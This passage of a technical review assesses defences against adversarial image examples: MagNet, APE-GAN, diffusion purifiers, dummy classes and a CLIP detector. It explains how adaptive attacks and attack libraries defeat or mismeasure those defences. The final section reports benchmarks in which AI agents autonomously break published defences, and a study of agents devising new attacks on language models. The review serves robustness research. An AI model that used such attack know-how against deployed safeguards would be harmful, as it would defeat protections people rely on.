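Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, showed that an attacker may not need to know about MagNet. They made untargeted examples against the undefended classifier using EAD, an elastic-net attack that favors changing few pixels, then tested them on the classifier protected by MagNet. At the best attack settings, about 90% succeeded on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10. The best rates for the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack were 10% and 52%.

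They then tried to strengthen MagNet. The table gives EAD's highest success rate against each version:

| Version of MagNet | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 90.2% | 79.8% |
| Two added detectors that compare probabilities | 55.6% | Already in the default |
| 256 filters per layer instead of 3 | 94.3% | 93.7% |
| Both changes | 66.3% | – |

The larger autoencoders helped against the Carlini–Wagner attack but made MagNet slightly easier for EAD to fool on MNIST and much easier on CIFAR-10. A defender who tested only with the L2 attack would have mistaken this change for an improvement. Meng and Chen's own results already suggested that MagNet was weak against sparse changes. Of the three Carlini–Wagner attacks, the L0 version got past MagNet most often, with 8% of its images on MNIST and 22.5% on CIFAR-10.

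The exact success rates are less certain than the gap between the two attacks. Lu and colleagues couldn't reproduce MagNet's published performance. The L2 attack succeeded 52% of the time against their CIFAR-10 version, far above the 20% or less that Meng and Chen found. It is also unclear how much larger EAD's changes were, because several rows of the results list an average L1 distortion smaller than the L2 distortion, which is impossible for any change to an image.

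### APE-GAN and its reconstructions

*APE-GAN* (Shen, Jin and colleagues, 2017) replaces the autoencoder with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator G is trained to turn an adversarial image back into the original, and the discriminator is trained to tell the generator's images from real ones. The generator's loss gives a weight of 0.7 to the mean squared pixel error and 0.3 to a term that rewards fooling the discriminator.

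Shen and colleagues trained APE-GAN's generator only on fast gradient sign examples, but reported that it also worked against the Carlini–Wagner attacks. With APE-GAN cleaning its input, the classifier mislabeled 1.5% of the L2 examples on MNIST and 30.5% on CIFAR-10. The same classifier mislabels 20.2% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images. They call these white-box attacks, but the attacker in their tests knew only the classifier, not the generator.

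To break the defense, Carlini and Wagner treated the generator and the classifier as one network, as they had with blurring, and replaced Z(x') in the margin loss with Z(G(x')). The attack always succeeded, and the average distortion rose from 2.04 to 2.17 on MNIST and from 0.43 to 0.72 on CIFAR-10.

APE-GAN made these changes larger instead of removing them. The attack images were at an average distance of 4.3 from the originals before cleaning and 5.8 after it, and faint lines in the attack images became darker in the reconstructions. These distances don't match the distortions of 2.17 and 0.72, and Carlini and Wagner don't explain the difference, so it's clear that the distance grew but not by how much. The attack had found inputs for which the generator itself makes large errors.

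### Noise training and bounded ReLU

In *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017) added ten noisy copies of each image to the training set, using Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.05 on CIFAR-10. The noise should make the network's confidence fall gradually around each image. They also replaced the usual ReLU with a bounded one, min(max(x, 0), 1), to stop a small change in the input from growing as it passes through the layers.

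The bounded ReLU comes with a proof that the outputs for an image and its altered version can differ by at most a fixed amount, whatever weights the network learns. The bound is true, but it doesn't rule out adversarial examples. If every output lies between 0 and 1, no two outputs can differ by more than 1, however small or large the change to the image, and a difference well under 1 can be enough to change the label.

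Zantedeschi and colleagues claimed that their defense forces attackers to make much larger, visible changes. They measured this with fast gradient sign steps, and the average change needed to alter the label rose from 0.202 to 0.471 times the image's norm. Their accuracy figures for the Carlini–Wagner attack come from examples made on another, undefended network. Even on that easier test, the full defense scored 74.78% on CIFAR-10, below the 77.79% of a network without it.

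Carlini and Wagner ran their unmodified L2 attack on the defended network, and it always succeeded. The average distortion on MNIST rose 26%, from 2.04 to 2.58, whereas it had appeared to more than double when measured with the fast gradient sign method. Noise training alone gave 2.66, so adding the bounded ReLU didn't help. Carlini and Wagner had to reimplement the defense because they couldn't obtain the original code.

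### Do all three defenses add 30%?

Carlini and Wagner write that all three defenses give about the same increase in robustness, roughly 30%. Their own measurements vary much more than that:

| Defense | MNIST | Increase | CIFAR-10 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagNet | 1.64 → 2.25 | 37% | 0.30 → 0.45 | 50% |
| Noise training with bounded ReLU | 2.04 → 2.58 | 26% | 0.56 → 0.67 | 20% |
| APE-GAN | 2.04 → 2.17 | 6% | 0.43 → 0.72 | 67% |

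The six increases average about 35%, so 30% is a fair summary of the whole table but a poor description of APE-GAN on either dataset. The rows aren't directly comparable, because the attacker didn't know MagNet's parameters and used κ = 1 to compensate, while the other two attacks had full knowledge and used κ = 0. The higher κ probably accounts for part of the extra distortion on MagNet.

Distortions also range from 0.30 to 0.56 across the undefended CIFAR-10 networks, so choosing a different classifier could matter more than adding any of these defenses. All the increases are small compared with the fivefold increase from dropout on CIFAR-10.

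### Diffusion-based purification

The leading input-cleaning defenses today are diffusion purifiers. They first add random noise ε to the input:

$$x_{\text{noisy}}=\sqrt{\alpha}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\epsilon$$

If α is 0.9, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, about ten times the size of an adversarial change of 8/255. The noise should drown out the change, and the diffusion model then rebuilds a natural image from the noisy one. As with MagNet, the classifier doesn't have to change.

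Many early tests saved memory by using a shortcut called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) instead of computing gradients through every denoising step. BPDA runs the purifier normally but computes gradients as if the purifier had returned the image unchanged. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, questioned the common assumption that BPDA was the strongest attack. Wang, Zheng and colleagues explain that it isn't, because diffusion models alter even clean images considerably. The shortcut works well on blurring and JPEG compression, which return something close to their input.

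Better attacks have sharply lowered the measured robustness of DiffPure, the standard purifier of this type. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) lists its accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 81.40% under BPDA and 51.25% under PGD with gradients estimated through the purifier, both with changes of at most 8/255. A version of DiffPure scored 0% under a newer attack that makes smooth, low-frequency changes.

That last attack comes from Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*. They found errors in the gradient code of earlier attacks, such as rounding that made the forward and backward passes use slightly different time steps. They also showed that an accurate gradient lets the attack exploit the diffusion model's mistakes, so the purifier helps produce images the classifier gets wrong. Carlini and Wagner had seen much the same effect with APE-GAN's generator.

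Earlier tests also missed failures because purification is random and they usually purified each finished attack image only once. An attacker can often submit the same image again. If each purification has a 10% chance of leading to a wrong label, the attack has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) had pointed out this risk in *DiffHammer*. When Kassis and colleagues counted repeated attempts and corrected the gradients, robust accuracy fell below 17.19%.

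A majority vote over several purified copies restored some robustness against attacks with a fixed norm limit. The low-frequency attack also defeated the vote, reducing accuracy to about zero. But this attack uses a measure of visual similarity instead of an Lp limit to keep its changes inconspicuous, so the result doesn't refute a claim of robustness to changes of at most 8/255.

Some newer purifiers have much better reported results. TARO repeatedly adjusts the image to agree with a diffusion model's output at several noise levels. Wesego and Rooshenas report 88.57% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD at 8/255, compared with 75.28% for the best hardened classifier in Bunzel's survey, but their test approximated the gradient. Under AutoAttack with gradients through the full process, one version's accuracy fell from 88.27% to 71.09%. Another version, which adds a model trained on adversarial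 examples, kept 87.50% in that test and 90.10% against the low-frequency attack. These stricter tests covered only 128 and 64 images, so it is too early to say that TARO withstands them.

Results on ImageNet are weaker. *NADD* (Nguyen and Ta, 2026) reports a record accuracy for purification defenses, 44.23% under AutoAttack at 4/255, so the defended model still misclassifies more than half of the attacked images.

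Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, put purifiers in front of an AI agent that shops from pictures of web pages. The attacker alters the photo of a wrong product, by up to 64/255, to make the agent choose it. With a diffusion purifier, the agent still chose correctly 85% of the time, compared with at most 40% for JPEG compression and other simple filters that reduced accuracy on clean pages no more than the purifier did. This attacker doesn't know about the purifier, so the 85% is comparable to MagNet's 99.5% in 2017, not to MagNet's results against attacks built using a copy of the defense. Lin and colleagues also cite an earlier test that shows how much such knowledge can matter. JPEG compression cut an attack's success rate on a similar agent from 93.3% to 21.6%, but optimizing the attack through the compression raised it to 53.3%.

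## What the attack can and cannot show as a test

Researchers still use the Carlini–Wagner attack to test new defenses. For each image, it gives the size of the smallest change it found. Most current rankings instead report robust accuracy within a fixed limit on the size of the change.

### From a list of distances to a curve

A fixed-limit attack looks for the most damaging change within a distance ε:

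$$\text{maximize } L(x+\delta)\quad\text{such that } \|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon,\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^n$$

It tests whether the network fails within that one limit. A minimum-distortion attack such as Carlini and Wagner's covers every limit at once. Suppose it finds adversarial examples for five images at L2 distances of 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, where 0 means that the network already mislabels the image. An image survives a limit if its distance is larger than the limit:

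| Limit ε | Images that survive | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| 0.25 | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 0 of 5 | 0% |

A fixed-limit test gives only one row of this table, and the choice of row can decide which network looks better. A second network with distances of 0, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3 would score 80% at a limit of 0.25, ahead of the first network, but 0% at 0.4. The mean of the first network's five distances, 0.38, equals the area under its full curve, so a paper that reports only the mean distance leaves out the curve's shape.

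Each distance is an upper bound, so the whole curve is too, and a better attack can only lower it. A fixed-limit attack can also produce a curve if the tester repeats it at different limits. *AttackBench* does this in ten runs, doubling or halving ε until one limit is too small and another is large enough, then narrowing the gap by binary search. But if a defense claims robustness only at 8/255, any adversarial example within that limit refutes the claim for that image, so the tester doesn't need to find a smaller change.

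An attack's success rate means little without a limit on how much the attack may change the image. A large enough change can turn a photo of a cat into a real photo of a dog, so a working attack with no limit should always succeed. Any lower rate points to a fault in the attack, and even a 100% rate is uninformative unless the report also gives the distances between the original and altered images.

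### The margin loss inside a fixed limit

Fixed-limit attacks can use Carlini and Wagner's loss without the rest of their method. In the untargeted case, PGD repeats the step

$$x'\leftarrow\Pi_\epsilon\big(x'+\alpha\cdot\text{sign}(\nabla L(x'))\big),\qquad L(x')=\max_{i\neq y}Z(x')_i-Z(x')_y$$

where y is the correct label and Π_ε moves the image back within ε of the original and into the legal pixel range. There is no distance term, so the attack needs no constant c. It doesn't need the floor at −κ either, because the limit already stops the image from moving too far. Some papers label this combination simply "C&W", although it shares only the loss with the original attack.

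AutoAttack uses a rescaled margin loss. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as the standard tool behind RobustBench, the reference ranking of robust classifiers. It combines four attacks, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists:

- untargeted Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with cross-entropy
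- targeted Auto-PGD with the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss
- a targeted version of the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, which looks for the smallest change
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients

If π₁, π₂ and π₃ are the classes with the three highest logits, the untargeted DLR loss is

$$\text{DLR}(x',y)=-\frac{Z_y-\max_{i\neq y}Z_i}{Z_{\pi_1}-Z_{\pi_3}}$$

The attack maximizes this value. With logits (5, 2, −1) and the first class correct, the value is −(5 − 2)/(5 − (−1)) = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves it at −0.5, so a distilled network's inflated logits wouldn't change the value. The denominator uses the third-highest logit because, if it used the second-highest, the fraction would equal −1 for every correctly classified image and have no gradient.

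Rescaling also changes the direction of the gradient. In the example, the gradient of the DLR loss with respect to the logits is (−1/12, 1/6, −1/12), while that of the plain margin is (−1, 1, 0). The DLR loss therefore also pushes down the third class, even though the attack only needs the second to overtake the first.

The targeted version replaces the strongest other class with the target t and averages two logits in the denominator:

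$$-\frac{Z_y-Z_t}{Z_{\pi_1}-\tfrac12(Z_{\pi_3}+Z_{\pi_4})}$$

The average keeps the fraction from becoming constant when the target happens to rank third.

### How the versions compare on AttackBench

AttackBench tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks. Its optimality score compares the area A under an attack's curve with the area A* that results from taking the smallest distance any attack found for each image:

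$$\xi=\frac{\rho_0\,\epsilon_0-A}{\rho_0\,\epsilon_0-A^*}$$

Here ρ₀ is the accuracy on unaltered images, and ε₀ is the limit at which the combined attacks reduce accuracy to zero. For the first network above, suppose the combined attacks found distances of 0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Then ε₀ is 0.6, A* is 0.28, and A, counted only up to 0.6, is 0.32. The score is (0.48 − 0.32)/(0.48 − 0.28), or 80%. A score of 100% means no tested attack did better on any image, but smaller changes that fool the network may still exist.

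The table shows how five public libraries' versions of the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack scored on the CIFAR-10 networks within the benchmark's limit of 2,000 passes per image.

| Version | Undefended | Certified defense | Adversarial training, unseen attacks | Adversarial training, extra data | Hidden gradients | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvLib | 96.0% | 58.2% | 81.3% | 94.4% | 79.0% | 81.8% |
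| Foolbox | 95.8% | 58.3% | 77.0% | 94.4% | 67.3% | 78.6% |
| CleverHans | 95.5% | 44.0% | 95.2% | 95.5% | 61.2% | 78.3% |
| ART | 84.8% | 46.6% | 88.6% | 68.8% | 58.0% | 69.4% |
| Torchattacks | 65.3% | 60.3% | 44.8% | 84.4% | 69.3% | 64.8% |
| Best of any attack | 98.9% | 88.7% | 98.0% | 98.4% | 95.8% | – |

On the undefended network, three of the five Carlini–Wagner versions come within four points of the best attack. They do much worse on the certified defense and the network with hidden gradients. No version ranks in the top five for L2 on either dataset. On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD and the 2018 attack by Rony and colleagues, which has no constant c, tie for first place with a mean of 92.9%.

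As in the L-infinity comparison, the limit on passes puts the attack at a disadvantage. The benchmark also ran only untargeted attacks, whereas Carlini and Wagner designed theirs to make the classifier output a label the attacker chooses.

Some of the differences between libraries have simple causes. ART computes the gradients of the two logits in the margin loss separately, so each step takes two backward passes and fewer steps fit within the limit. ART also starts Auto-PGD from five random points instead of one, and its L1 score for that attack on CIFAR-10 is 26%, compared with 90.9% for the original code.

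The loss function may matter even more. On ImageNet, AdvLib's Auto-PGD, which uses the DLR loss by default, scored 95.9% for L2 and 97% for L-infinity, while the original code, run with cross-entropy, scored 36.2% and 39.1%. The two versions AttackBench compared differed in more than the loss, though, and on CIFAR-10 their L-infinity scores differed by less than two points on three of the five networks.

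The same version can also perform very differently on different networks. AdvLib's L-infinity Carlini–Wagner attack scored 94.9% on one adversarially trained network and 0.6% on another. It succeeded on every image both times, but its changes to the images must have been far larger than necessary on the second network.

In their 2025 follow-up, Cinà and colleagues advise testers to check a library's code before relying on it. They also note that the European AI Act sets robustness requirements for high-risk systems. A faulty attack could make such a system appear to meet them. The follow-up gives no new scores for the Carlini–Wagner attack.

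### A library without the search for c

Torchattacks fixes c at 1 and runs 50 steps by default. According to its documentation, it leaves out the binary search over c because the search takes too long. The best c varies widely between images, so a fixed value of 1 is too low for some, which then look robust, and far too high for others, which the attack can change more than necessary.

When the attack fails, the program returns the original image. These failures make the network look strong if a tester counts changed labels, but weak if the tester averages the distance over all returned images, because each failure counts as a distance of zero.

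The published code has two further problems:

- It doesn't shrink the pixel range slightly before taking the arctanh, as Carlini's program does, so pixels that start at exactly 0 or 1 can never change. On an MNIST digit, the attack can't touch the black background.
- It finds the strongest other class by setting the correct class's logit to zero and taking the maximum. With logits (−1, −3, −5), the program computes a margin of 0 instead of 2, and the attack has no gradient to follow. In a targeted attack, a target class with a negative logit gets no upward push.

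AttackBench gave the Torchattacks version more than 50 steps, but that version still succeeded only 72.9% of the time on the network adversarially trained with extra data, where Foolbox's version always succeeded. On the undefended network, the Torchattacks version always succeeded, but its score of 65.3% means that its changes were much larger than necessary.

### When a defense hides its gradients

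A correct implementation of the attack can still fail because of the defense. Suppose a defense rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the margin loss has zero gradient and the attack makes no progress. An attacker can get around this by using BPDA, which testers also used on purifiers, to ignore the rounding when computing gradients.

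*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, showed in 2018 how common this was. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), seven of the nine defenses they examined from one leading conference relied on hidden or misleading gradients, and adapted attacks got past all seven. Tramèr and colleagues later examined thirteen defenses published between 2018 and 2020 and broke every one.

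AttackBench includes a defense of this kind, which keeps only the strongest activations in each layer. ART's Carlini–Wagner L2 attack had a 36.9% success rate against it, but that figure includes the roughly 34.5% of images that the network mislabels without any attack. The attack therefore fooled the network on fewer than 4% of the images it had labeled correctly, even with no distance limit. Foolbox's version reached 99.3%, and Auto-PGD reached 100%. A tester who used only ART's version could have concluded that the network was almost unbreakable.

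A defense tested against many standard attacks still needs to be tested against an adaptive one. Azimi, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *QShield*, use eight attacks, including Carlini–Wagner, to test a classifier that contains a quantum circuit. In their review of earlier defenses, they write that a meaningful test requires adaptive white-box attacks.

### Dummy classes

A recent defense scored high under AutoAttack without hiding its gradients. It gives a K-class network 2K outputs, so that each real class has its own dummy class. The network is trained to assign adversarial examples to the dummy class of their correct label. When a dummy class has the highest logit, the system returns the matching real class.

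Suppose the correct class has a logit of 4, its dummy has 5, and the strongest other real class has 1. An ordinary untargeted attack has reached its goal, because some class now outranks the correct one, but the system still returns the right label. To fool it, the attack must satisfy

$$\max_{i\notin\{y,\,y+K\}}Z_i>\max\big(Z_y,\,Z_{y+K}\big)$$

where y + K is the dummy class of the correct label y. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, built an attack that lowers both classes at once. It uses two cross-entropy terms, one for the correct class and one for its dummy, and gives more weight to whichever has the higher logit. The table shows the accuracy left on CIFAR-10 with changes of at most 8/255. The three defenses add dummy classes to different forms of adversarial training.

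| Training method | PGD | Carlini–Wagner loss | AutoAttack | DAWA, 100 steps | DAWA, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 62.71% | 73.03% | 58.61% | 32.01% | 29.52% |
| MART | 57.81% | 58.23% | 50.18% | 40.65% | 39.83% |
| Consistency-AT | 63.80% | 74.90% | 57.18% | 34.04% | 31.32% |

AutoAttack used 4,900 steps, but against the first defense DAWA typically overtook it within three steps. A figure in the paper gives slightly different numbers for that defense, 56.80% under AutoAttack and 26.42% under the longer DAWA. The Carlini–Wagner loss did worst, behind even PGD with cross-entropy. A likely reason is that the untargeted margin loss raises only the highest-scoring incorrect class, which here is usually the dummy class.

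The targeted loss that Carlini and Wagner proposed in 2016 doesn't have this flaw. It reaches zero only when the target outranks every other output, including the dummy. If the target is a wrong real class, the system must then return a wrong label. AutoAttack's targeted DLR loss compares only the target and the correct class in its numerator, so the dummy can still rank highest. Yu and colleagues don't report a test with the original targeted loss, so we don't know how well it would work in practice.

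### A detector based on CLIP

*A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a detector that needs no access to the classifier and no adversarial examples for training. The detector uses CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space, to measure how similar an image is to ten phrases, such as "An image with noise". It combines the results into one score, using weights set with 200 clean images.

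They report the AUROC, which is the chance that a random adversarial image scores higher than a random clean one. Guessing would give 50%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, the detector did much worse on images from the Carlini–Wagner attack than on those from PGD:

| Classifier | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | 99.67% | 78.03% | 77.55% |
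| ResNet-34 | 98.01% | 86.27% | 85.64% |
| DeiT-Small | 98.16% | 77.31% | 78.62% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 95.38% | 62.83% | 63.47% |

Krakover and colleagues attribute the gap to the shape of the changes. Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool changes tend to follow edges in the image, while PGD changes look more like noise, which CLIP picks up easily. Size is another plausible cause, because PGD had a limit of 8/255 while the other two attacks look for the smallest change that works. The comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

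The software may also have affected the Carlini–Wagner figures. Krakover and colleagues used Torchattacks, which returns the original image when an attack fails, and they don't say whether they removed such images. If half of the supposed adversarial images were unaltered, even a perfect detector would score only 75%. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since DeepFool, which has no constant c to set, gave nearly the same results.

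All the attacks in the paper's main text target the classifier alone, so the detector faced no adaptive attack there. Such an attack would be easy to build, because each step from the image to the detector's score has a gradient. An attacker could add a penalty for scores above the detection threshold, as Carlini and Wagner did against MagNet. Until someone tries this, the results apply only to attackers who don't know about the detector. The results also lack detection rates at a fixed false positive rate, which Carlini and Wagner asked for in 2017.

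### Baseline or replacement?

The Carlini–Wagner attack is worth keeping in a test. The distances it finds can be compared with results going back to 2016, and its small changes reveal weaknesses that PGD at 8/255 can miss, as with the CLIP detector. Its objective is also easy to extend with terms for detectors, filters or random patterns.

Newer attacks are better than the Carlini–Wagner attack at finding the smallest change. AttackBench found that nearly all the top attacks separate the length of each step from the length of the gradient, and that none of them uses a fixed step size. The Carlini–Wagner attack depends, through c, on the size of the gradient, and its learning rate is fixed. A tester who wants a robustness curve would do better with a newer attack, and can still borrow the margin loss, adapted to the defense. A paper that includes the original attack for comparison should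 state the library, the number of steps, how c was chosen, and how failures were handled.

### AI agents that break defenses

Adapting an attack to each new defense takes expert work, and AI agents can now do some of it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could break published image defenses on their own, given a description of each defense and its code. It has 51 implementations of defenses from 46 papers, plus 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. The strongest combination of agents broke 37% of the research implementations and 87% of the simplified ones.

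Success on the simplified code poorly predicted success on the research code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the simplified defenses but 13% of the research ones, and the newer Claude Opus 4 broke 79% and 30%. In the March 2025 version of the paper, the best agent broke only 21% of the research defenses. Models have improved considerably since these tests, so the published rates probably understate what current agents can do.

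Carlini and colleagues caution that some of the benchmark's implementations may be simplified or poorly tuned, so breaking one doesn't settle whether a full, well-tuned version of the defense would work. The models could also have seen published attacks on some of the defenses during training, although adding the attack paper to an agent's instructions didn't significantly raise its success rate.

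*Claudini* (2026) reports that agents can also devise new attack algorithms against language models and argues that this kind of automated search should become the minimum test for a defense.
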